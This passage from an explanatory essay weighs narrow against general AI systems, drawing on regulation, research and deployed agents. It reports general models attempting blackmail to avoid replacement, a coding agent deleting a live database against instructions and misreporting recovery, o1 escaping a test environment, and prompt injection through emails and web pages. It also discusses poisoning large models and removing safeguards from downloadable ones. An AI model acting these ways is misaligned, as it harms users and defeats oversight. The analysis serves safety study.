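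Supervision doesn't prevent every failure either. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into four Tesla crashes in sun glare, fog or dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. A year later it opened another, covering about 2.9 million vehicles, after reports that cars had run red lights and entered oncoming lanes. These investigations don't establish that Tesla's wider domain made its software worse, because its cars also have different sensors from Waymo's and there is no comparable narrow version of its software.

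When Tesla started its own taxi service in June 2025, it initially limited the cars to part of Austin and put an employee in the front passenger seat. It began removing that employee from some cars in January 2026. Tesla was evidently willing to let its software drive in far more places with a driver responsible for the car than without one.

### Laws that tie testing to a stated use

Some laws limit the burden of testing by requiring evidence only for the uses that a developer declares. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, including software, for their intended use, which it determines from the maker's claims and other evidence. For most devices that need FDA clearance, the maker gets it by showing that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, which must have the same intended use. A company whose software finds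 lung tumours in scans has to submit new evidence before it can advertise the software for detecting strokes too.

This makes each added medical task expensive, which gives companies a reason to keep their devices narrow. Since December 2022, the FDA has had explicit legal power to approve a plan for future updates in advance, so that those updates don't need a new review. It issued final guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024. The updates still have to stay within the device's intended use. A general chatbot that answers medical questions usually avoids FDA review if its maker doesn't market it for diagnosis or treatment. A company can therefore face stricter testing for a device with one declared medical task than for a chatbot that people use for hundreds of undeclared ones.

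The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. The provider must state the system's intended purpose, including the context and conditions of use, and test that it performs consistently for that purpose. These duties were originally due to take effect in August 2026 for most such systems and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

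General-purpose models don't fit this approach well, since they have no single purpose to test. The Act therefore sets separate duties for their developers, which began to apply on 2 August 2025 and which the European Commission has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026. Developers must document how they trained and tested a model and give information to companies that build on it. For the most powerful models, they must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, such as help with serious cyberattacks. These duties don't require developers to show that a model is reliable at each task people might give it.

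The duty to test falls on whoever turns the model into a high-risk system. For example, a company that adapts a general chatbot to screen job applicants can become the legal provider of a high-risk system, and it then has to test the system for that purpose.

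## Are narrow systems safer?

A narrow system can't cause harms that require abilities or permissions it lacks. Evidence from robots, software agents and medical models is mixed on whether it also makes fewer ordinary mistakes. Most of the safety that people expect from narrow systems comes from limits on what a system may do, and an operator can often put the same limits on a general model. Narrow training adds protection mainly when those limits fail or someone removes them.

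Ordinary mistakes and large harms need separate treatment because reducing the number of mistakes may barely reduce the damage. If P(a) is the chance that an agent takes the harmful action a during a job, and h(a) is what that action costs, then

expected harm per job = Σ P(a) · h(a)

Suppose an AI customer-service agent issues a wrong refund in one job out of 100, costing $50, and wipes the customer database in one job out of a million, costing $5 million. Wrong refunds cost an average of 50 cents per job, and deletions cost $5. Halving the refund errors through better training would save 25 cents per job. Removing the agent's ability to delete the database would save $5 per job, even though its success rate would hardly change.

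### The case for narrow systems

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) describes a future in which very capable AI takes the form of many separate services instead of one all-purpose agent, which he calls Comprehensive AI Services. One service might translate documents, while another designs circuits. When people want something new, a service for developing AI builds another service to do it. Together, the services can take on almost any task, while each has a bounded job. Drexler's example of a safe service is translation, which could become superhuman without becoming dangerous.

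Drexler's proposal limits the tasks a deployed system performs, but not how broadly it is trained. Drexler argues that a system can have a bounded task without bounded knowledge. A translation service, for example, may need to know about law, cookery and football to translate well.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, worries about AI systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he wants governments to prevent companies from building systems that match or exceed top human ability in all three at once. Governments would cap the computing power used to train and run AI, and make developers of the most dangerous systems liable for any harm, even if the developers had been careful.

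In *Engineering the future*, a chapter published by Keep The Future Human, Aguirre ranks AI systems by how many of three properties they combine: autonomy, generality and high capability. Aguirre worries least about systems with only one, such as an auction-bidding bot (autonomous), a small language model (general) or AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program (highly capable). Systems with two are more useful but riskier. A general system can therefore be acceptable if it is weak or closely supervised, and narrowness is just one way to avoid the dangerous combination of all three.

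El-Mhamdi and colleagues base their argument on computer security, where engineers divide a large program into modules, describe exactly what each one should do, and test each separately. SHA-256, for example, turns any file into a short fingerprint. Because it does nothing else, cryptographers have been able to study it thoroughly for decades, and software everywhere relies on it. An exact description also shows which permissions a module needs, so engineers can withhold the rest. A model that classifies images needs the images and a processor, but not the internet or the keyboard. Without access to those, an attacker who takes control of the model can do less damage.

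Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, mentioned studies in the New York Times in October 2025 in which general models deceived their operators or attempted blackmail. He argued that AlphaFold and Waymo's driving software won't do this because "their operating parameters are much narrower." Goforth's *Stop Deploying General-Purpose AI Models For Everything* quotes the passage.

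Marcus is right about blackmail. AlphaFold outputs the positions of atoms, and Waymo's software controls a car, so neither can send a threatening email. But a general model without access to email couldn't send one either. In Anthropic's 2025 blackmail experiments, the models could read and send email at a fictional company, where they found a plan to replace them and evidence of an executive's affair. Narrow systems also make ordinary mistakes. Waymo's cars, for example, have driven into floodwater and passed stopped school buses.

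### Are large models easier to attack?

El-Mhamdi and colleagues also argue that general models give attackers more places to interfere (a larger attack surface). A model that accepts long inputs gives people more room to write prompts that get it to break its rules. General models are also trained on text from across the web, and malicious material is harder to spot in such a varied collection than in a uniform one.

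A model with more parameters is easier to poison, or corrupt through its training data. Suppose many contributors each propose a change to every parameter, and honest proposals vary independently by about one unit per parameter. With d parameters, a typical honest proposal is about √d units from the average, which is 10 units for 100 parameters and about 31,600 for a billion. A filter that rejects only proposals unusually far from the average will therefore accept an attacker's proposal that is about √d units away in a direction the attacker chose. Checking each parameter separately doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker can shift every parameter by one unit in the chosen direction. More elaborate filters do better but take more computing.

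This is a good argument for small models, but it doesn't show that specialised ones are safer. El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that a system that performs only a few tasks may still have trillions of parameters. A recommendation algorithm that only ranks videos can be enormous, and it learns from the behaviour of millions of people, some of whom run fake accounts.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge a limit to their argument for clear specifications. Nobody can write a complete test of whether a translation is good or a moderation decision is correct. A full description might run to millions of lines, and people would disagree about what it should contain. El-Mhamdi and colleagues suggest specifying who decides instead. In one project, donors, recipients, volunteers and a charity all helped set the rules that software used to allocate donated food. This may make the decisions fairer, but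 it doesn't give a tester a right answer to compare the output with. A system that only translates is therefore easier to test than a general assistant, but never as easy to test as SHA-256.

### The deleted database

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an investor who was using the agent to build an app. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. Lemkin had told the agent not to change anything without permission. Afterwards the agent wrote that the data couldn't be restored, but Lemkin recovered it.

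A narrower model would probably not have prevented this. Creating and deleting database tables is ordinary programming work, so any competent model built only for coding would have learned both. Narrower permissions would have prevented it. The agent didn't need access to the live data while building the app, and programmers usually work on a separate test copy. After the incident, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would separate test and live databases automatically. With that separation, the same mistake would destroy only test data.

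Lemkin's instruction was also a limit, but it worked only if the agent followed it. If an agent follows such an instruction 99.9% of the time, the chance that it breaks it at least once in 1,000 independent opportunities is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. An agent with no password for the live database can't change it, even if it ignores the instruction.

Strict permissions also have drawbacks. Someone has to move finished changes to the live system, and a person who approves hundreds of changes a day may stop reading them. Some jobs also require a dangerous permission, such as deleting a customer's data when the customer asks. In that case, an operator can limit the agent to deleting one record at a time and keep a backup that the agent can't reach.

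### Danger within a single field

A narrow system can still do enormous harm. A model that designs viruses or attacks computer networks doesn't need to be good at anything else, as Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* points out.

Researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, showed in 2022 that a narrow system can be put to dangerous use. Their software for designing drug molecules normally penalised those it predicted would be toxic. When they changed it to reward toxicity instead, it produced 40,000 candidates in under six hours, including the nerve agent VX and new molecules that it predicted would be even more toxic. The researchers made none of them, and manufacturing a nerve agent is much harder than finding its formula.

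The software had a clear specification and could only list molecules. Neither limit helped, because the harm came from the task the software was built for. Limiting a system's scope prevents harm from tasks outside that scope, but not from its intended task.

Drexler and Aguirre both accept that narrow systems can be misused. Drexler lists helping malicious people among the risks of AI services, and Keep The Future Human calls for strong restrictions on which powerful tools developers may release to the public. But narrow systems make such restrictions easier to apply. A government could require a licence for virus-design software without affecting anyone else, whereas a general model may have the same ability inside a product people also use for homework and recipes.

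### Situations outside the field

A narrow system may also fail to recognise that a situation is outside its field. Many classifiers give each permitted answer a score z and convert the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ e^(z_j)

Suppose a program for reading chest X-rays has only two answers, "pneumonia" and "healthy", and someone gives it a photograph of a sandwich. If the scores for those answers are 3 and 0, the program reports pneumonia with 95% confidence. It can't report that the picture shows a sandwich. Developers can add a separate check for unfamiliar inputs, but the check may also miss some.

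A failure of this kind contributed to the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. The safety driver, who could have braked, was looking at a phone.

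Narrow systems can also have strange weaknesses within their field. KataGo plays Go far better than any human, but researchers trained another program to find its weaknesses, and that program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo. It got KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounded and captured the group before KataGo detected the threat. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the trick and won 14 games out of 15. Aguirre regards such weaknesses as a possible drawback of narrowness. But people can also fool general models with odd inputs, so narrow training is at most part of the explanation.

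El-Mhamdi and colleagues also warn against too much specialisation. They compare it to hypertelia, the biological term for an organ growing so much that it hinders the animal, like antlers too heavy for a deer. A tool that fits one setting too closely may stop working when the setting changes.

Drexler's distinction between a system's task and its knowledge is the best answer to this problem. A system can have broad training, which helps it recognise unusual situations, and still have permission to do only one job. The Toyota robots that were trained broadly and then fine-tuned coped best with changed lighting and unfamiliar surroundings, which supports the case for broad training. If broad knowledge makes a system safer when conditions change, narrowing its training could make it more dangerous, even though narrowing its permissions makes it safer.

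### Joining narrow systems together

A collection of narrow services can do general work, as Drexler intends, but joining them creates new ways to fail. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of a seemingly harmless language model that only drafts replies to emails. If other software sends its drafts automatically, a malicious email can make the model write replies that spread the attack to other people. The number of connections can also grow much faster than the number of services. If every service can message every other, n services form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten services and 4,950 for a hundred. Testing each service alone would miss failures that arise from their interactions.

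Aguirre also favours combining limited components, if people can monitor and understand how they work together. This assumes that safe parts, properly arranged, make a safe whole. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested a version of that assumption by giving the same job to a single agent and to a team.

One job was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so reaching 95% meant treating at least 27 people. Even with no unnecessary treatment, the average cost would be

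(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

No software could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between missing patients and overspending.

The team's project manager divided the work into eight parts and gave one to each of eight coding agents, which couldn't message one another. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

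The results were quite different on another job, in which agents had to build a news recommender that attracted readers without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. An operator therefore can't predict how safely a team will behave by testing one agent or by observing the same team on a different job.

#### Why the teams did worse

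Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished sepsis software on real data or to discover that it missed patients. Those that did discover the problem were less likely to try to fix it. Operators often want agents to stay within their assigned tasks, but no agent in these teams was assigned to check the whole program.

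The table shows how many more sepsis cases other arrangements caught than the ordinary team did, averaged over the models. The last column shows how much of that gain remains after adjusting statistically for whether any agent tested the software, noticed the harm and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Gain over ordinary team (points) | Gain after adjustment (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
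| Team with group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with safety lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The adjustment removes 84% of the single agent's advantage, which fits the explanation. This isn't proof, because the language model that identified these behaviours from the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome. The explanation also worked less well for the news recommender.

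The safety lead was one of the coding agents, responsible for the whole system's safety and able to change any file. The safety document stated the system's safety requirements, and the manager wrote it before dividing up the work. The document seems to have helped by making agents more cautious, since they didn't test the software any more often. Using both the lead and the document was the most reliable remedy, though Opus 4.6 was still 8 points behind the single agent on the news recommender. The gain from the group chat could have been due to chance. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems.

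Every agent in a team ran on the same general model, so the study tested narrow roles rather than narrow models. A team of narrow models could do worse, because a model trained only to write one component might not recognise that the finished software was missing patients. But different models might catch each other's mistakes more often than copies of one model do. The study also covered only Anthropic's models.

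The remedy that worked best fits poorly with the idea of bounded services, because it gave one agent a view of the whole system and the power to change any part of it. That is close to the general agent that Drexler's services were supposed to replace. A person could fill that role instead if they understood the system and had time to check it.

### Will tools remain tools?

Aguirre wants AI to remain a tool under human direction. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed something similar in the early 2010s. His example was Google Maps, which displays the best route and lets a person decide whether to follow it. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer, argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents, which carry out their own decisions, will outcompete such tools.

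Part of the argument is that as an AI becomes more capable and works faster, safeguards such as human review take up a larger share of the total time. Suppose an AI takes nine minutes to prepare a decision and a person takes one minute to check it. The check takes a tenth of the total time. If the AI becomes 100 times faster, its part takes 5.4 seconds and the check takes 92% of the total. Removing the person would then make the process about 12 times faster.

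The safeguard may also become less useful. When people and chess programs first played as teams, the people improved the results by choosing among the programs' suggested moves. By around 2007, according to Gwern, human errors, including clicks on the wrong square, were increasingly deciding games. A person who can no longer judge an AI's decisions slows the system down without making it much safer.

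Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more capable. A system that can choose which data to study, which experiment to run or how long to work on a problem can learn more from the same resources. An agent can also limit itself to giving advice, so with enough training it should be at least as good as any tool. This part of Gwern's argument has held up well, because later training, including reinforcement learning, has supplied a growing share of recent progress. However, much of a language model's ability comes from pretraining on fixed text, which involves no action.

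The argument is about autonomy, though, and narrow systems can be autonomous. A Waymo car is an agent that does one job. Drexler's proposal also allows for agents, as one kind of service among many, and he expects competition to create little pressure to hand strategic decisions over to AI. That is plausible where decisions take weeks and a minute of human checking makes no difference, but less so in trading or warfare, where speed can decide the outcome. If autonomy is hard to resist, limits on what agents may do matter more, although market pressure works against those limits too.

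### Is a restricted general model as safe as a narrow one?

An operator can put a general model behind a narrow interface. For example, the surrounding software could accept only "approve" or "deny" as an answer to each refund request. The model could still make wrong decisions, but it couldn't send an email or explain how to make a nerve agent. As long as the interface works, this protects against accidents nearly as well as using a model that never learned to do those things.

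The unused abilities are still in the model, however, and may matter if the interface has a flaw. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book on AI risk, describes a 2024 case in which OpenAI's o1 got out of its test environment. The model was supposed to break into a server, but the server had failed to start. o1 found that the testers had accidentally left their server management software accessible, and used it to start the server with a command that revealed the answer. A model trained only to sort refund requests couldn't have exploited such an opening, so operators have to build restrictions more carefully for more capable models.

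Restrictions can also disappear. An operator may add tools later, or an attacker may steal the model and run it without the original software. Once anyone can download a model, users can usually remove its safeguards, as Aguirre notes. A modest amount of further training can undo such a model's refusal to discuss nerve agents, so the refusal offers little protection.

Specializing a general model after training doesn't reliably make it safer. Fine-tuning it on refunds makes it better at refunds, but it may keep its knowledge of chemistry, and fine-tuning on flawed data can even cause emergent misalignment. Pruning might remove unwanted abilities, but when Michaud and colleagues pruned small networks, the unwanted skill could often partly return.

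Leaving dangerous material out of the training data from the start works better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered material about dangerous biology out of the text they used to train models with 6.9 billion parameters. On other subjects, the models performed as well as models trained on unfiltered text. They also remained poor at the dangerous topics after further training on up to 300 million tokens of text about them, much more than earlier safeguards had withstood.

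Such a model is still a generalist, so a developer can remove one dangerous field without giving up the benefits of broad training. This works best for knowledge that is rare and easy to separate from everything else. Removing the ability to attack computers from a model that has to write good software would be much harder, because both draw on the same skills. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so an operator who adds a search tool may restore much of what the developer removed.

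## Why do companies build and buy general systems?

Companies build general systems because one expensive model can earn money from many uses. Other companies buy these systems because adapting a general model to a new task usually costs much less than building a specialized one. A specialized model is worth paying for when a company does one task very often or when each failure is expensive. Many companies that buy a general model use it for only a few tasks, but the personal assistants that OpenAI and Meta released in 2026 are deployed for a much wider range.

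### Why general models cost less per task

Training a model costs the same whether people then use it for one task or a thousand. If training costs F, each use costs c to run, and people use the model N times, the average cost per use is

F/N + c

OpenAI has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). If each made one request a week, a $500 million training budget would come to less than one cent per request over a year. For a specialist model with a million requests a year, the same budget would come to $500 per request. Nobody would spend that much on such a model, so specialist models usually have smaller budgets. That may partly explain why GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT at answering questions about company reports.

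A company can also adapt a general model at little expense, by writing instructions for it, connecting it to the company's documents or fine-tuning it. A common method of fine-tuning, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small number of new ones. For a block of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters, it might add two smaller blocks of 4,096 by 8, which together have 0.4% as many parameters. The robot model GEN-1 needed only about an hour of robot data per task.

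Broadening a specialist model is much harder than specializing a general one. Hasan, Oettl and Samila (2025) point out in *From Model Design to Organizational Design* that training a specialist on unrelated material often makes it forget what it could do before. A company that doesn't know which tasks it will want to automate next year therefore takes less risk by starting with a general model.

A company with twenty specialist models has twenty sets of training data, tests and updates to look after. Kerry and Mishra (2025), in *The myth of the monolith*, give the example of customer-service chatbots, which increasingly use one generative model to classify requests, find information and personalise replies, jobs that once needed separate models. However, replacing a shared model can disturb every task at once, whereas updating a specialist model affects only its own task.

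Rare tasks seldom justify building a specialised model. Suppose an office handles 200 unusual customs forms a year, and each takes an employee 15 minutes. That is 50 hours of work, or $3,000 at $60 an hour, so a specialised model that costs $50,000 to build would take more than 16 years to pay for itself. It would also have few examples to learn from. Writing instructions for a general model might take an afternoon. Most organisations have many tasks like this, and a general model may be the only affordable way to automate them.

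Some customers also want a single assistant because their tasks cross several fields. When OpenAI designed LifeVal, its test of everyday tasks, it surveyed 3,995 people about what they wanted a personal assistant to do (杨, 2026, *OpenAI 发布 LifeVal 基准*). The test includes childcare, health, personal finance, shopping and government paperwork. To choose a kindergarten, for example, an assistant has to weigh the location, the family's budget and the parents' commute. Specialists could each handle one of these, but someone would have to combine their answers.

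### Who checks the answers?

A general model may look cheaper than it is because the buyer's staff have to check its work. Hasan, Oettl and Samila explain this with their Generality-Accuracy-Simplicity framework. Generality is the range of situations a model can handle, and accuracy is how well its outputs match reality. Simplicity covers both how easy the model is to use and how uncomplicated it is inside. The framework adapts an idea from social psychology that no theory can be general, accurate and simple at once.

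Hasan and colleagues draw the trade-off with the formula

S = 1 − (A^α + G^α)^β

where S, A and G are simplicity, accuracy and generality, and α and β are positive numbers that set the shape of the curve. If α is 2, β is 1 and simplicity stays at 0.5, then A² + G² = 0.5. Raising generality from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers accuracy from 0.5 to about 0.37. A developer can instead raise both to 0.6 by letting simplicity fall to 0.28, which means building a more complicated system.

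The formula is only an illustration, since the paper doesn't fit it to data. It is also hard to test, because Hasan and colleagues count technical design, infrastructure, governance and specialist staff as complexity but have no overall measure of it. When GPT-4 was both more general and more accurate than BloombergGPT, they could attribute this to greater hidden complexity, and they could explain almost any other result the same way. The framework therefore gives little reason to expect a wider system to be less reliable.

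A chat window is simple to use because the developer has handled the training and computing, but the person who asks a question often still has to notice when the answer is wrong. In one survey that Hasan and colleagues cite, only 16% of people who used generative AI said that it completed the task for them.

In a 2025 study, legal experts graded AI models' answers to 185 patent law questions. The models had a casebook to work from, but 14% to 31% of their answers were unacceptable, depending on the model. Reviewing the answers took the graders longer than writing correct ones themselves would have. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes.

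Fewer mistakes don't necessarily save much time, though. Suppose a person checks every answer and rewrites the fraction q that are wrong. Using the model saves time only if

checking time < (1 − q) × writing time

If a person takes 30 minutes to write an answer and has to rewrite the 20% that the model gets wrong, using the model saves time only when checking each answer takes less than 24 minutes. If the model gets only 2% wrong, the limit rises to 29.4 minutes. A tenfold drop in errors therefore saves about five minutes per answer, while a format that cuts checking time from 20 minutes to 5 saves 15. Reliability saves more time when it is high enough that people can stop checking every answer.

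Some providers check the work themselves and sell the finished product, which costs more but means the buyer doesn't have to check it. A specialized system needs checking too, but a company that uses it for one task can build a test and reuse it. With a general assistant, each employee may be checking a different kind of work.

### When does a specialist pay for itself?

The following example uses invented figures. A specialist costs $180,000 more to build than adapting a general model. It fails one percentage point less often, and the company will use it 100,000 times, so it prevents 1,000 failures. If N is the number of uses, Δp the difference in failure rates, L the loss per failure and C the extra cost of building the specialist, the specialist is cheaper when

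N · Δp · L > C

| Loss per failure | Extra losses with the general model | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $50,000 | General model, by $130,000 |
| $180 | $180,000 | Equal |
| $500 | $500,000 | Specialist, by $320,000 |

Whether the one-point difference justifies building the specialist depends on how much each failure costs. A support desk that loses $50 on each wrong answer should adapt the general model, while a lender that loses $500 on each wrong decision should build the specialist.

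The number of uses matters just as much. If each failure costs $50, the specialist pays for itself after 360,000 uses. At $500 per failure, it does so after 36,000. This favours specialists for repetitive work and general models for almost everything else.

A specialist can also lose its advantage before it has paid for itself. Suppose a general model would fail 1,000 more times than a specialist over 100,000 uses, and each failure costs $250. The extra failures would cost $250,000, so the specialist looks like the better purchase if its added cost is lower than that. But if a newer general model closes three-quarters of the gap halfway through, the extra failures fall to 625 and cost $156,250. If the specialist's added cost was higher than that, the company would have saved money by waiting. General models have improved so quickly that buyers should allow for this, although switching to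 a new model has costs too.

Buyers may also not know the difference in failure rates. As with the robots, telling 98% reliability from 99% takes about 2,300 attempts with each system. A company that tests both systems on 100 cases could easily choose the worse one, and if failures are expensive, that mistake could cost more than the extra testing.

#### When someone else bears the loss

The calculation changes if the company doesn't pay for all the damage. Suppose each failure costs $500, but the company bears only $100 and other people bear the rest. The general model's extra failures then cost the company $100,000, so it saves $80,000 by not building the specialist, while other people lose $400,000. With everyone's losses included, the specialist would have been $320,000 cheaper.

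In this example, the company has a financial reason to build the specialist only if it bears more than 36% of the loss. Its share depends on the law and on whether the people harmed notice the mistake, can prove who caused it and think a claim is worth the trouble. The company can therefore most easily ignore small losses spread over many people.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2026) describes an agent that helps clinicians get approval from insurers. Its developers learn about some mistakes only later, through lost money or delays in approving a patient's treatment. Patients have to wait when approval is delayed, and the clinic may bear part of the financial loss.

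People affected by a product they never chose can't switch to another one, as dissatisfied customers can. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, reports concerns that Meta's assistant could build up a memory of its users' friends, relatives and contacts. A company that considers only its customers' complaints will miss that kind of harm.

### Buying general models for narrow jobs

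Companies that put agents to work usually take a general model and restrict it. Pan and colleagues studied this between April and November 2025 by interviewing 20 teams with agents in use or in trials and separately surveying 306 people who build agents. Their main survey results cover the 86 respondents whose agents were in use or in trials.

Of the 20 teams, 14 (70%) used models as they came, without fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Five used some fine-tuning, and one used models trained by reinforcement learning. Teams that avoided further training said it took a lot of work, which they would have to repeat whenever they switched to a new model version. Seventeen teams used closed models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Running these models cost little compared with the pay of the doctors or engineers whose time they saved.

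Sixty people answered the survey's question about how many steps an agent takes before a person has to intervene. Of these, 68% said ten or fewer, and 47% said fewer than five. With so few respondents, the margin of error on the 68% is about 12 percentage points either way. The respondents may also be unrepresentative, because many came from the researchers' own networks and events.

A company can keep an agent's errors from building up by having an employee check its work every ten steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 50-step job without a mistake only about 61% of the time. If the employee repairs any mistakes at each check, the job can still be completed, but the reliability then comes partly from the employee's time, with about one ten-step block to repair in every two jobs.

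A limit on steps doesn't by itself make an agent narrow, since an agent could answer questions about anything in three steps and a tax agent could spend 200 on a single return. The interviews are better evidence of the scope of deployed agents. In 16 of the 20 cases, people had laid out the sequence of work in advance. The insurance agent, for example, always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each stage but can't switch to a different job.

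The teams also restricted what their agents could change:

- An agent that investigated software failures could write reports for engineers but couldn't alter the live system.
- Some agents that could make changes worked in an isolated copy, where other software checked the result before it went live.
- One agent had only the access rights of the employee using it.
- Agents for outside customers often searched only chosen documents and needed a person's approval at important points.

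Only one team let its agent explore freely, and only in an isolated environment with strict automatic checks.

These practices fit Drexler's distinction between a system's task and its knowledge. They don't prove that the restrictions made the agents more reliable, because Pan and colleagues didn't compare the restricted agents with similar but less restricted ones. Pan and colleagues also studied agents that had reached use or trials, and failed projects may have had restrictions too.

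The limits may be looser now. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) reports that in December 2025 the best model tested failed about 40% of 150 customer-support tasks at an imaginary computer-parts shop. The researchers took this as a sign that companies limited agents to ten steps because the models weren't good enough for more. Models have improved a great deal since then. But companies also limit agents because mistakes are expensive and hard to spot, and a better model only partly removes those reasons.

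### Assistants for almost everything

In September 2026, OpenAI released Dots, its agents inside ChatGPT, and Meta released an agent called Muse. Both are personal agents with few limits on the kind of task they take on, and both can act without a new request each time. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes Dots as "built to handle everything." These releases fit Gwern's argument that tools which only give advice tend to become agents.

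OpenAI's dots can watch for an increase in a user's internet bill and look for a better deal, or search several websites for a flat. They can also send emails and buy things, depending on which accounts the user connects. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended dots from its $100-a-month plan to the $20 one on 2 December. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* adds that they are switched on by default for large organisations.

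OpenAI limits Dots, its always-on AI agents, mainly through permissions. Users set rules for what a dot may do on its own. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that American subscribers can approve a dot's purchases through ChatGPT's payment feature. A dot can also sign in to a website with a saved password if the user agrees.

Approval can cover more than the user expects. Once a ChatGPT dot signs in to a website, it stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the browser's cookies, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). A web page may also contain hidden instructions meant to take control of an agent, and OpenAI says its protections reduce this risk but don't remove it. Asking for approval more often would give users more control, but they would also have to keep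 checking the agent's work.

Employees have less freedom than private users in at least one respect. Someone with a personal ChatGPT account can sometimes choose "Always allow" for a connected app, so that the agent doesn't have to ask again. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, this option isn't available to members of company-managed accounts or for actions that need extra safety review. OpenAI also offers organisations "specialist dots", so even this very general product has narrower versions for work.

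OpenAI's LifeVal test gives some idea of how well the underlying models do such tasks. GPT-6 Astra averaged 80.6% across its 169 tasks, compared with 49.3% for the older GPT-5.2, according to PyTorchKR's *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크* (2026). The scores for three published examples ranged from 90.4% for planning meals for a parent with diabetes to 98.0% for organising flood volunteers. All three are well above the average, so other tasks must have scored below it. Because a task can earn partial credit, the average isn't a success rate, and it doesn't show whether a model succeeds every time. OpenAI hasn't published the full set of tasks or its grading method, so outsiders can't tell which tasks scored poorly.

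#### Muse's early mistakes

People had downloaded Muse more than 10 million times by 18 November, according to Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026). In internal posts seen by Reuters, Meta employees complained about unexpected messages from Muse, including details of orders they hadn't placed and childcare requests they hadn't made. One employee, who normally asked it about tides and weather for fishing, received the balances of two bank accounts. He had never discussed banking with Muse and feared that it was showing him someone else's data.

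Meta had given Muse built-in prompts to start conversations between sessions, and Muse made up subjects to talk about. A member of Meta's AI team thought the random messages were made up, and *This seems like an extreme privacy violation* (Ma, 2026) reports that this was confirmed. Inventing a message is less serious than leaking a stranger's bank balance, but the employee had no way to tell which had happened.

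Another employee got a reminder from Muse to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, although she didn't recall giving Muse access to other apps. A colleague found that Muse had access to notifications on his Android phone by default. Meta replied that Android users have to opt in before any app can read their notifications. It also said that employees test versions of Muse that differ from the public one.

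Meta's AI agent, Muse, negotiated the sale of an item on Facebook Marketplace, gave the buyer the seller's address and arranged a collection without the seller realising that someone was coming. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, notes that it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used ones the seller had already given.

These reports don't show how often Muse fails. A few bad messages among millions of users could mean a very low failure rate, or just be the ones someone noticed and reported. But the reports do show how a wide scope changes which failures are possible. A fishing app that invents facts may get the tide wrong, which matters, but its users would hardly believe it had seen their bank account. An assistant that can only draft replies to buyers can't send a buyer an invitation to the seller's home.

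### What pushes companies back towards narrow systems?

Cost, legal responsibility and other companies' rules mostly limit what a general system is used for. Only cost gives developers much reason to train it for a narrower range of tasks.

#### Cheaper small models

Large models are expensive to run for simple work. OpenAI at first offered Dots only on its most expensive plan, partly because they use so much computing power. In November 2026 it began sending some of their tasks to cheaper models. Forlini reports that one of these, GPT-6.2 Sol, costs about one-seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks.

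If a company sent 80% of its tasks to a model that costs $1 per task and the rest to one that costs $7, the average would be

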